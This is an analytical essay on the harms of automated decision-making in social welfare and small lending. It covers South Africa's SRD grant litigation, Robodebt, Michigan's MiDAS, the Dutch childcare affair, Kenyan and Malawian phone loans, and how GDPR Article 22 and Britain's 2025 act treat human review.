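Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, studied how people miss out on the grant by surveying 900 poor adults who had not received it in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. The researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that is suing the government over the grant. Because everyone in the sample had missed a payment and the researchers judged eligibility from self-reported income, the survey is useful for showing how exclusion happens but cannot show how common it is nationally.

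A quarter of the respondents who had never received the grant had never applied, although about 70% of these people seemed eligible. Some thought they did not qualify, and others did not know how to apply or had no device to apply on.

Among people who did apply, 71% of refusals were for income from another source. This usually meant the bank check had found more than R624 coming into the account. The researchers asked those who had failed the check what the money was.

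| What the deposit was | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| One-off help, including possible transfers within a household | 109 |
| Money received for somebody else | 51 |
| Pay for work | 31 |
| Child support grant or maintenance | 12 |
| Gift | 10 |
| Loan | 5 |
| Something else, or unclear | 12 |

Only 31 of the 230 answers mentioned pay. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members, who sometimes paid into the respondent's account. Another had received money from her sister to get to a job interview. Buhle Sibya's R1,000 for her mother's burial was therefore not an isolated case.

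The bank check can also count the same money twice. If a woman earns R1,000 and passes R700 to her husband for food, both accounts are over the limit, although the couple has only R1,000 between them. Someone with irregular work who earns R900 in one month and nothing in the next two averages R300 a month, but still loses one month's grant.

The government databases have a simpler problem, which is outdated information. The agency refused an average of 13 survey respondents a month because a database showed them receiving student aid, but the researchers found no respondent who was receiving it.

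### What the 33% figure measures

The applicants' 33% figure for wrongful exclusion is an upper estimate, not the result of an audit. According to Roberts, their lawyer, Jason Brickhill, told the appeal court that database errors "may be as high as" 33%. A similar figure in the High Court papers, about 35%, came from a 2021 report by a South African research unit. The unit estimated that the government was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, reasoning that unemployment records were one to two years old and that people move in and out of work quickly.

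Those figures are the share of eligible people whom the databases exclude, so they do not mean that a third of all refusals are wrong. They also leave out mistakes by the bank check, which the agency made part of the main assessment later. The current error rate could be higher or lower, but both sides accept that the databases are unreliable, and the state has not produced a better estimate.

### Appeals that repeated the same checks

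An applicant has 90 days to appeal online. The regulations provide for human review by requiring the minister to appoint people to a tribunal that decides these appeals. But the rules bar new evidence, and Howson and colleagues say that an appeal only repeats the same bank and database checks.

The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023) reports that between 0.5% and 0.83% of appeals succeeded from July to October 2022. Each month, people lodged 1.2 to 1.5 million appeals against refusals for having too much money, and all of them failed. Brickhill told the appeal court that people still lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99% fail.

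The 99% failure rate is strong evidence that the appeals are useless, but only weak evidence of how many of the people appealing were entitled to the grant. Nearly all appeals should fail if the original decisions were nearly all correct, but these appeals would also fail if the decisions were wrong, because nobody considers what the deposit was for. A later section compares appeal records from other systems.

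In the survey, 84% of applicants had appealed at least once, and 5.3% had won an appeal. This is roughly consistent with the official rate, because many people appeal month after month. Others stopped trying. One told the researchers, "The appeal doesn't change anything." Another went to an agency office, found the queue too long and could not afford the fare to go back.

Herman van Eeden, representing the department and the agency, told the appeal court that applicants learn why they were refused and can correct their details in the relevant database. That might help someone listed in the student-aid records by mistake, but it would not have helped Sibya, because her bank's record was accurate.

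### The High Court ruling

The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023, with sworn statements from 79 people who had been refused or left unpaid. Judge Leonard Twala ruled almost entirely in their favour on 23 January 2025.

Twala accepted that a state paying out public money needs safeguards against fraud and error, but found that these safeguards served to keep eligible people out and save money. He noted that the agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its reports. He also thought it absurd to expect applicants to keep government databases up to date.

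The judge struck down the rules that allowed the database and bank checks. He also ordered the government to take applications at the agency's offices and to accept new evidence on appeal. Under his ruling, "income" means money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that the person has a legal right to. The agency may still ask applicants about gifts, but a burial contribution would no longer count against them.

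Twala declared the current amounts of the grant and the limit invalid and gave the government four months to produce a plan for raising them. He did not set new amounts or order back pay for people whom the agency had wrongly refused. Even if his ruling survives the appeal, it will not by itself compensate Sibya for the months she missed.

### The state's defence

The state's main argument is cost. The Treasury told the High Court that leaving gifts and loans out of the income test could add up to R60 billion a year. That estimate looks high. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people whom the government considers poor enough to qualify would cost about R81 billion a year, R43.5 billion more than paying the current 8.5 million recipients. The extra cost could reach R60 billion only if millions of people outside that group also qualified, or if the grant rose.

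On appeal, the Treasury put the cost of everything the applicants want, including a larger grant and a higher limit, at R93 billion or more. Roberts gives the upper figure as R109 billion, but Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, gives R139 billion. Brickhill replied that these are the most expensive options and that Twala left the size of each increase to the government. By his account, the R20 increase in 2024 cost about R2 billion, less than 1% of spending on social grants.

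The Treasury also argues that no other method proves a person's income as reliably as the bank check, and that those who pass are clearly the neediest. The check does measure deposits better than an 18-month-old tax record can. But the survey suggests that deposits are a poor measure of whether someone can support herself, especially where relatives share bank accounts and help each other through bad months.

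Van Eeden's most practical argument was that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" in a system that holds about 15 million people. This is probably right about the monthly check, since 15 million cases at five minutes each would occupy about 7,800 full-time staff. It is much less convincing about appeals, because a million appeals at five minutes each would need only about 520 people. Even at R500,000 a year each, they would cost about R260 million, less than 1% of the grant's R33.6 billion budget for 2024/25. Appeals would probably rise if people thought they could win, and some would take longer than five minutes, but the agency could have someone read an explanation of a deposit without abandoning automation.

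Judge Pieter Meyer asked the state why staff at the agency's offices could not help people who cannot afford a phone. The state pointed to its self-help kiosks, which Brickhill said exist only at some offices.

The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November. That day, the department told Parliament that it could not finalise a policy for permanent income support until the court ruled, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has extended the present grant until March 2028. The old rules remain in force, and the agency is extending the bank check. May's *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* describes contracts under which six banks check recipients of other grants, including child support and old-age grants, every six months.

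### Australia's Robodebt

South Africa's bank check looks at one month in isolation. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the opposite mistake by averaging income over a whole year. From 2016, the welfare agency compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. When the figures did not match and the person did not supply payslips or bank statements, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

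Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefit. Her income for the year is 13 × $1,000 = $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. If the first $300 does not affect the benefit and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents, the software concludes that the agency overpaid her by

0.5 × (500 − 300) = $100 a fortnight

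Over 13 fortnights on benefit, that becomes a debt of $1,300, although she owes nothing.

Averaging can also create a false debt for somebody who was on benefit all year. Suppose a man receives a $500 benefit each fortnight and earns all of his $13,000 in two fortnights. He should lose only $1,000, the full benefit for those two fortnights, because a benefit cannot fall below zero. Averaging takes $100 from each of the 26 payments, or $2,600 in total, so he appears to owe another $1,600. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits often don't have.

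Before the scheme, staff investigated mismatches and could ask an employer for payroll records. Automation moved this work to claimants, who might need payslips from several years earlier. Investigations rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In early versions, the first letter did not include the scheme's helpline number. The agency sent debts to private collectors and took some people's tax refunds.

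Some people who appealed won. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that average income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his decisions in a higher forum, where a loss would have been public and harder to ignore, and it kept using averages to claim debts from everyone else. An appeal system can work for the few people who use it and still leave the faulty rule in place.

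The scheme collapsed after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, sued in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. Justice Bernard Murphy later found that the government had asserted at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and settled a class action for A$112 million, including legal costs. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned of the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The claimants' lawyers used evidence from the commission to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

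### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia's and used software to accuse people of fraud. From October 2013, the system, MiDAS, compared claims with employers' records. It could also spread earnings over weeks in which a person had not worked. When it found a mismatch, it sent an online questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. If the person did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty without any staff reviewing the case.

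State law set the penalty at four times the overpayment, so a person accused of fraudulently receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 including the repayment, plus interest. About 40,000 people were accused. Many had stopped using their online accounts when they found work, and they often learned of the finding after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

Lawyers for unemployed workers noticed the pattern and sued, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. The agency refunded about $21 million after a review found the very high error rates described earlier. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could also seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights, and the state settled for another $20 million a few months later.

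### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and then checked whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, a model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff handled the highest-scoring ones. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

Amnesty International's 2021 report on the affair, *Xenophobic Machines*, explains that officials were not told why a case had scored highly. They had to search the whole file for something wrong. Unlike the British caseworkers who check a mix of flagged and random requests for advances, the Dutch officials knew that a flagged case was supposed to be risky, but they could not test the reason.

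If a parent had failed to pay or document even a small part of her own contribution, the authority could reclaim the entire year's benefit. Over several years, this often added up to tens of thousands of euros. The authority also labelled many parents' conduct as deliberate or grossly negligent, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. Many parents lost their savings, and some lost their homes.

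Objecting did not help much. The authority often asked for more evidence without explaining what was missing, and it did not give courts all the relevant documents. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Parents, their lawyer Eva González Pérez, journalists and a few members of Parliament exposed the affair. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000 and the cancellation of many debts, but years of delay in assessing parents' full losses have added to the harm.

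### A mistaken match in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to link records about the same person or household across government databases. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that the system had confused Bismillah Bee's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name, and her family lost its subsidised food. Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, many without notice. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in person. By the time of Al Jazeera's report, officials had processed 205,734 requests for a recheck and found 15,471 of the households eligible, or 7.5%. That is much lower than the error rates in Michigan, but the true rate may be higher because some officials had trusted the software over documents that families showed them.

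### How claimants came to carry the burden of proof

In each of these systems, the software flagged a claimant as suspect, and the agency treated the flag as a finding unless the claimant disproved it. This default can do more harm than the software's error rate suggests. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people whose records do not match, and 800 of them owe nothing. If half of each group never answers, treating silence as an admission creates 400 false debts, even if staff correctly clear everyone who replies. If the agency had to prove each debt, it would not charge those 400 people, but it would need staff to investigate the 100 silent people who do owe money.

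People also need to know what to disprove. South Africa's agency records the reason for most refusals as an "alternative income source", which does not identify the deposit or explain why it counts. Roberts reports that lawyers for the Global Center on AI Governance, a friend of the court in the South African appeal, argued that an automated decision about survival support requires individual and intelligible reasons. Dutch officials could not have given such reasons because they did not have them.

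The harm usually started before any review. A South African applicant goes without the grant for the month in question, and a successful appeal comes too late to buy food that month. Australians and Michiganders lost tax refunds that they then had to recover. Losing the money also makes it harder to appeal, because people are less able to travel to an office or pay a lawyer.

### What the software caused, and what it did not

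Asking whether people would still have suffered if the software had worked perfectly helps separate the causes. Correct matching would have preserved Bismillah Bee's food benefits, and accurate databases would have prevented South Africa's student-aid refusals. Better records would fix many of these data and software failures.

Better software would not have helped Sibya, because officials had chosen to count every deposit as support. Robodebt's arithmetic was also correct, but the scheme was wrong to use an average to prove a debt. Australian staff had sometimes used averages before the scheme, but automation removed most of the checks around that method and applied it to hundreds of thousands of people.

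Software played an even smaller part in the Dutch affair. The model singled out some parents unfairly, but many others were suspected because human fraud teams were investigating their childcare agency. The law and the courts then allowed the authority to reclaim the entire benefit over a small fault. The punishment would have been just as harsh under a perfectly fair model, though distributed differently. In Michigan, 44% of the accusations that people helped to make were wrong, so automation made a bad process much worse but did not create all of its problems.

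Budgets help explain why agencies were slow to correct themselves. Australia had counted on savings from recovered debts, and the Dutch government expected its extra fraud checks to pay for themselves. Howson told Daily Maverick that South Africa's Treasury set the grant's budget without basing it on how many people were in need, and that the barriers followed. The state denies that it designed the checks to exclude eligible people. But it budgeted for far fewer people than it considered poor enough to qualify, so the money would have run out if it had approved all of them.

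Approvals for South Africa's grant almost halved in April 2022, when the government lowered the income limit and closed the alternatives to applying online. Some people lost the grant because the new limit excluded them, and others because they could not get online. Because the changes coincided, it is hard to tell exactly how much each contributed to the fall, and no published figure separates the two groups.

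## What goes wrong with automated small loans

Wrongly refusing a benefits claim clearly harms the claimant, because the agency owes money to everyone who qualifies. The harm from refusing a phone loan is less clear, because nobody is entitled to one and a borrower who cannot repay may end up worse off than if she had been refused. Knowing what these loans do for people when the process works helps in judging what goes wrong.

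### The case for automation

Automated lending reaches people banks had left out. M-Shwari, a Kenyan phone loan, requires six months of mobile-money use instead of a credit history. For *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (2019), Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri surveyed customers close to M-Shwari's approval threshold. Only 6% of these customers' households had received a bank loan in the previous two years, and 2% a microfinance loan. In 2024 a quarter of Kenyan adults borrowed only from mobile-money providers, according to Citizen Digital's *Bank borrowing in Kenya shrinks as many opt for mobile money loans*.

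Automation also makes these loans cheap enough to offer, since paying an officer to decide each one could use up the interest on a loan of a few dollars. Without automated loans, many people would therefore have no loan. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that qualifying for M-Shwari raised the share of people with any loan by 11 percentage points, from 46%, and they saw no sign that M-Shwari loans replaced other borrowing.

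Software can also avoid an officer's prejudice. The Egyptian loan officers described earlier approved the same application more often when it had a man's name on it. A program that is not given the name cannot do this, but it may still pick up the same pattern from other data, and treating applicants equally would not by itself produce equal lending. *Kenya's credit market landscape* (Gwer and Juma, 2024) analysed five years of records at Creditinfo, one of Kenya's three credit bureaus, where most loans are phone or other digital loans. Women were about 42% of borrowers but 36% of those with new negative listings. Lenders may be passing over some women who would repay, or fewer women may be asking for loans.

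In India, the central bank's governor has argued most strongly for automation. In *Winning in the AI Era*, a speech to bankers in Mumbai on 11 August, Malhotra (2026) said that models could use cash flows, tax filings and utility payments to assess gig workers and small firms without formal accounts, at a fraction of the usual cost per loan. He also insisted that a bank remains responsible for its decisions and that "the model decided" is never an acceptable answer to a customer. Telangana Today (2026) reports that he also ruled out blaming the vendor.

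C.S. Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, warned on 19 November that biased systems could exclude rural borrowers, small businesses and people without conventional credit histories (The Pioneer, *AI must not deny credit to small borrowers*, 2026). These are largely the people Malhotra hopes AI will reach. Both men could be right, since a model that accepts many new borrowers can still reject some groups unfairly. Checking this would require comparing software and loan officers on the same applicants, and Malhotra's speech cites no such study.

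### What borrowers gained

Three studies have measured how phone loans affected people in Africa. The Nigerian study approved applicants at random. The Kenyan and Malawian studies compared customers who scored just above the threshold for a loan with those just below it. The two groups are otherwise similar, so later differences between them probably come from access to the loans. The Malawian study, *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023), examines Kutchova, a loan offered through the phone network Airtel.

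| | Kenya | Malawi | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total borrowed | $40 in 18 months | $5.70 in nine months | $56 in about three months |
| Clearest benefit | 6.3 percentage points less likely to cut spending after a shock such as illness or job loss | 12 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with their finances | Well-being up by 0.281 standard deviations |
| No clear effect | Savings, assets | Savings, debt | Income, spending |

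The Kenyan benefit was useful but limited. About 68% of people who just missed the threshold had to cut spending after a shock, compared with around 62% of those who qualified. Brailovskaya and colleagues, writing on VoxEU, call the effect real but somewhat modest. Their own result in Malawi is harder to explain. Satisfaction was 12 points higher among people who barely qualified, even though only a third of them took a loan and average borrowing was about $2 per person. Perhaps people felt safer knowing they could borrow, but most of the other measures of financial security showed no significant change.

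In Nigeria, 94% of those surveyed did not regret borrowing. Björkegren and colleagues also looked for a debt trap like the one found among American payday borrowers, who underestimate how much they will borrow in future. The Nigerians overestimated their future borrowing, putting the chance that they would borrow again within 30 days at 62% on average, when 42% did. The researchers texted survey invitations to everyone in the trial but analysed answers from only about 3%, and people in trouble with the lender may have been less willing to reply.

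Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* summarises the wider research. Causal studies have not found that these loans harm borrowers on average, while descriptive studies have documented debt stress, overcharging and predatory collection. Both can be true. If 90 borrowers each gain $5 and ten each lose $40, the average gain is 50 cents, but ten people still have a serious problem. The studies also leave out some harms. The Malawian study could not measure the effect of a negative credit listing because the lender had not reported anyone to a credit bureau. The Kenyan study is better evidence on this point because M-Shwari reports defaults and the survey took place nearly two years after people opened their accounts.

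### Accounts in somebody else's name

A lender first has to establish who is borrowing. According to The Standard's *Crisis as mobile lenders blacklist 2.5 million borrowers*, fraud was one cause of unpaid digital loans in Kenya, where some accounts had been registered with stolen data. It is unclear how many accounts were affected. Someone whose details were stolen may discover the debt only when a collector calls or another lender refuses them a loan. People who are given a defaulter's old phone number face a similar problem.

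Credit bureaus are badly placed to catch loans taken out with stolen identity numbers. Kenyan lenders must submit their records in a standard template, and the bureaus check that each record follows the rules for its fields and format. A stolen identity number is real and in the right format, so it would probably pass. Lenders also report phone loans daily or in real time, whereas other loans need only a monthly report, so a false debt can spread within a day.

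The best time for a person to step in is before the lender pays out. Software can refer an application to staff when the name on the identity document differs from the name on the mobile-money account. Most names will match, so this should be affordable even for small loans. This check would not stop a thief who had also registered the mobile-money account in the victim's name. The next opportunity is the first missed payment, when an employee could try to reach the supposed borrower without using the number on the application.

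### Refusals and limits without reasons

M-Shwari scores every customer when she opens an account but does not tell her the score. She learns only how much she can borrow, which is nothing if she scored below the threshold.

When Airtel relaunched Kutchova in 2019, a scoring firm rated about 590,000 customers who had never used it, on a scale from 374 to 912. About 44,000 of them reached the threshold of 834. Airtel had chosen that threshold to make roughly 50,000 customers eligible, including some earlier borrowers, because the partner bank had only enough cash to serve that many. A customer who scored 833 might reasonably have assumed that something in her record counted against her, and been surprised to learn that the bank had too little money to lend.

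A reviewer who opened the customer's file would have found nothing to correct. Only the people who set the threshold could have changed the result, and only if the bank had found more cash. They could at least have told customers that places were limited, which would have spared some of them from looking for a fault in their own behaviour.

Changes to credit limits can be just as hard to understand. M-Shwari's first limit ranges from about $1 to $100, and the bank calculates it with a separate formula from the score. Customers can raise their limits by saving and repaying on time, but Bharadwaj and colleagues note that customers see only the new limit and never the score behind it. A cut could seriously affect a market trader who had counted on the loan to buy stock, and she would have just as little information to explain it. Figures on how often lenders cut limits without warning are hard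 to find, partly because a cut doesn't count as a refusal if the customer can still borrow something.

A lender that changes its formula usually alters many limits at once. Before the change takes effect, the lender could warn everyone affected and have staff look at a sample of the customers who would lose most, without reviewing every account.

### Loans to people who cannot repay

The Central Bank of Kenya's *Financial Sector Stability Report* (2025) found that 83.1% of outstanding lending in loans under KSh1,000 (about $8) was seriously overdue, as was 69.4% in loans between KSh1,000 and KSh5,000.

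The share of tiny loans that fail can be much lower than 83%, because good loans leave the lender's books within weeks, while bad ones can stay for months or years. Suppose a lender makes 100 one-month loans every month, ten of which are never repaid, and keeps each bad loan on its books for a year. At any time it has 100 current loans and 120 bad ones, so 55% of the loans on its books are bad, although only 10% of the loans it makes fail. The central bank's figures are also inconsistent. Its report gives a ratio of about 16% for digital lenders as a whole, but the lowest ratio for any loan size is 16.4%, and an average cannot be lower than all the numbers in it.

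The Nigerian trial is a better guide to how often borrowers default. Only 7% of loans ended in default, but 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once, because many people took several loans. That sample included people whom the lender approved despite low scores, so the lender's normal customers probably defaulted less often. In Kenya, the default rate on credit of all kinds rose from 10.7% in 2021 to 16.6% in 2024, according to a national household survey (FSD Kenya, *2024 FinAccess household survey infographic*, 2024).

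GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, surveyed more than 500 borrowers in each of five countries for its *Financial Health Report 2024* (2024). GSMA's summary, *Does digital credit lead to over-indebtedness?*, reports that more than half of borrowers in the African countries and 38% in India struggled with repayments. In Kenya, repayments could take 34% of a household's monthly income. The survey also linked digital credit to falling behind on debts, but this may be because people who are already short of money are more likely to seek a fast loan. The Indian figure is weak evidence about digital loans because only 2% of the Indian borrowers surveyed, perhaps ten people, had taken one.

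Some lenders have little reason to avoid borrowers who will struggle to repay. A Malawian who borrowed 1,000 kwacha (about $1.40) from Kutchova paid a fee of 100 kwacha if they repaid on time, 225 if they repaid just after the deadline, and 325 if they were at least 15 days late. The scoring firm ranked customers by "predicted profitability". Brailovskaya and colleagues suspect that the score actually predicted repayment, but they point out that late payers who eventually pay are the most profitable customers, and they expect future scores to take this into account. Such scores could favour people for whom the loan is a bad fit.

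A credit manager could have reviewed the overall results without assessing each $1.40 loan. Borrowers repaid only 38% of Kutchova loans in full and on time. They repaid another 47% in full but late and 4% only in part, and repaid nothing on the other 11%. Given those results, someone should have asked whether 15 days was long enough, or whether borrowers knew when the money was due.

### Negative listings over tiny debts

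Until a few years ago, Kenyan lenders reported people to credit bureaus over debts too small for most banks to pursue. MicroSave's *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019) counted 2.2 million Kenyans with bad digital loans from 2016 to 2018, about half of whom owed less than $10. A survey by the credit bureau TransUnion, reported in Business Daily, found 316,455 people with negative listings for less than KSh100, enough to buy a small loaf of bread and half a litre of milk.

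A negative listing can harm a borrower far more than the debt itself. Critics accused banks of refusing anyone with a negative record without reading the rest of the report, and some employers ask applicants for a clean record. The Kenyan government evidently took the complaint about banks seriously. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* describes a fine, introduced in 2020, of KSh2 million for each person a lender refused because of a negative listing.

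The number of people with new negative listings at Creditinfo has since fallen, from 2.2 million in 2019 to about 934,000 in 2023. Part of the fall came about because the central bank stopped unregulated digital lenders from reporting to the bureaus in April 2020. Gwer and Juma also found that 69% of people with a negative record later received another loan, so a listing does not usually end a person's access to credit. That figure does not show how long they waited or how much more they paid. Someone a bank turned away may have gone back to an expensive phone lender.

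Employees could check each small debt before reporting it, but a phone call might cost more than the lender was owed. Setting a minimum debt for reporting would be cheaper. If someone at the lender or the central bank had barred listings for debts under KSh100, that one decision would have protected more than 300,000 people, including any who did not really owe the money.

### Automated collection

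When a Kutchova loan falls due, software tries to take the money from the borrower's mobile-money account. Many borrowers who missed the deadline had enough in their accounts to repay. The software collected the debt anyway and added a late fee, so these borrowers paid more even though the lender got its money back with almost no delay.

The published terms gave the late fee as 2.5% for every 15 days. The software charged 12.5%, then another 10% if the borrower had not paid 15 days later. First-time borrowers could learn the real fee only from a text message sent 22 hours before the deadline, after they had taken the loan. The researchers found the real fee in the loan records. An employee who compared those records with the published terms would have found it too, and an engineer could have set the software to collect on time, without a fee, from anyone who had the money.

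Educating borrowers did not solve the problem. In an experiment, customers who took a 15-minute phone lesson on the interest, deadline and late fees learned more about the loans. But they became slightly more likely to borrow, and the share who had defaulted nine months later rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 19.7%. The lesson used the published late fee because the researchers did not yet know the real one. Even so, the result suggests that explaining a loan's risks is a poor substitute for fixing its terms.

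Software design also determines how much a collection system can take. M-Shwari can claim a customer's savings with the same bank but cannot take money from her M-Pesa account, which she may need for food or rent.

Human collectors have treated borrowers worse. Brailovskaya and colleagues note that unlicensed Indian lending apps used such aggressive tactics that Google removed many of them from its app store. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) explains that the bank began to license lenders after the public complained about high costs, unethical collection and abuse of personal information. Kim and Duvendack (2025) point out that academics have done little research on these problems, so their scale is uncertain. A human collector can hear that a borrower is ill or that the debt belongs to someone else, but this helps only if the lender lets the collector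 pause the case.

### Tracing a refusal to the wrong data

For each Kutchova loan, Airtel ran the service and supplied the customer data, FDH Bank provided the money, and an outside firm calculated the scores. A customer could not have worked out from her phone which company had set the fee, chosen the threshold or produced her score. Airtel also told borrowers that it would report defaults to a credit bureau, although it said privately that it had never done so.

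Suppose a thief uses a Kenyan woman's stolen details to borrow KSh500 and never repays it. A year later she applies for a loan through a different app and is refused. The table shows the steps from the refusal back to its source.

| Company | What it knows | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| App | The lender refused her | Nothing, though it can pass on her question |
| Lender that refused her | Her score was below its threshold | Its own decision |
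| Score supplier | A negative listing lowered her score | Its formula, but not the listing |
| Credit bureau | Which lender reported the debt | Its own record, once someone establishes the error |
| Lender that reported the debt | The details on the false account | The false debt |

Every company except the last, which accepted a thief as a customer, may have done its part correctly. She is also least likely to contact that last company, because she has never dealt with it. Kenya had 281 licensed digital lenders at the end of September (Pulse Kenya, *281 digital lenders in Kenya*, 2026), and more than 2,000 unregulated credit providers also have approval to share data with the bureaus. Without the lender's name, she is unlikely to guess which one holds the false account.

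Finding the right lender may not be enough to correct the error. Kenya requires licensed digital lenders to send their data to all three credit bureaus, so the lender and each bureau may hold the same error. A bureau may keep a record for up to five years but can delete it earlier if it is wrong. The score supplier then has to calculate a new score, and the lender that refused her has to reconsider her application. If any of these companies fails to act on the correction, she may be refused again next month.

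Responsibility is split among several companies because each has a contract with the next, while the borrower usually deals only with the app. Malhotra addresses part of this problem by proposing that banks' contracts with AI suppliers include rights to audit the model, get an explanation and replace the supplier. A bank with those rights could find out that a listing had caused the refusal. But it has no such contract with the rival lender that reported the debt, so it cannot correct the data even though it is answerable for its own decision.

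Few efforts to protect borrowers have focused on redress. Izaguirre and colleagues catalogued 160 initiatives around the world to make digital credit safer. Of these, 108 aimed to prevent problems, and only 19 dealt with inadequate redress.

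## What the law counts as human review

When software refuses someone a loan or stops a benefit, the law may entitle that person to be told about the decision, to get reasons for it and to have a human reconsider it. Countries differ on all three. Many grant these rights only when software made the decision alone, so they need a test of whether a human reviewer took a real part in it. Without such a test, an organisation could avoid these obligations by having someone sign off on the software's results.

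### Article 22 and the decisions it covers

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect, as Rijo notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The article is not limited to AI, so even a program that only adds up bank deposits can fall under it.

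European data protection authorities treat Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. It has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Lenders would normally rely on contract or consent, and benefits agencies on a law.

A loan often involves two companies, and each can say that the other made the decision. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, a lender refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information. It argued that its formula was a trade secret and that the lender had made the decision. The lender had never seen the formula and could not have explained it, so neither company would have explained the score to the applicant.

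The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court handling the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The test is harder to apply when staff do more of the work. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants probably draws strongly on the score, but it is less clear whether one that reads their files and refuses 60 does.

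The largest penalty under Article 22 concerns drivers rather than borrowers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about how it made these decisions.

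The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 (the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026)). Uber has appealed. It told reporters that it had ended these practices by 2022 and that it now has human reviews and lets drivers dispute a suspension (Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026)). If the fine is upheld, a European lender would have to take seriously the risk of using similar software on borrowers.

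### Europe's proposed change and Britain's new law

The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22 through its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would replace a ban that has limited exceptions. One change would settle whether a decision can be "necessary" for a contract when a human could have made it instead. A person can nearly always decide on a loan, so under a strict reading lenders could rarely use the contract exception.

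The member states have resisted the Commission's changes. Barczentewicz, who favours those changes, reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the governments' draft of May 2026 returned to the old wording about a "right not to be subject" to such decisions. The draft also moved the point about contracts to the preamble, where it guides interpretation but does not bind in the same way. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament had to wait until the Parliament had its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 was therefore still unamended at that point.

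Britain kept the European ban on significant automated decisions after leaving the EU but has now dropped most of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, organisations may generally automate such decisions. The stricter limits now apply only to decisions that use specially protected data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, give them access to a human, and let them make their case and contest the result.

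Sargeant argues in *Mind the Gap* that limiting the strictest protection to sensitive data misunderstands how discrimination works, because other data can stand in for sensitive data. The British government conceded that the change would probably increase automated decisions and could lead to discrimination, but considered the risk proportionate to the economic benefit. A 1998 act had already allowed a computer to make social security decisions on the minister's behalf. New Zealand is considering a 2026 bill that would let software make more kinds of benefit decisions.

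### Whether anyone has to tell the person

The GDPR requires an organisation to disclose that it makes automated decisions, but the organisation can do this when it collects the data. A borrower may have received the only notice months before the decision, in a privacy policy she didn't read. Rijo observes that most people discover an automated decision by using their separate right to ask what data an organisation holds about them. A person would only think to ask if she already suspected such a decision.

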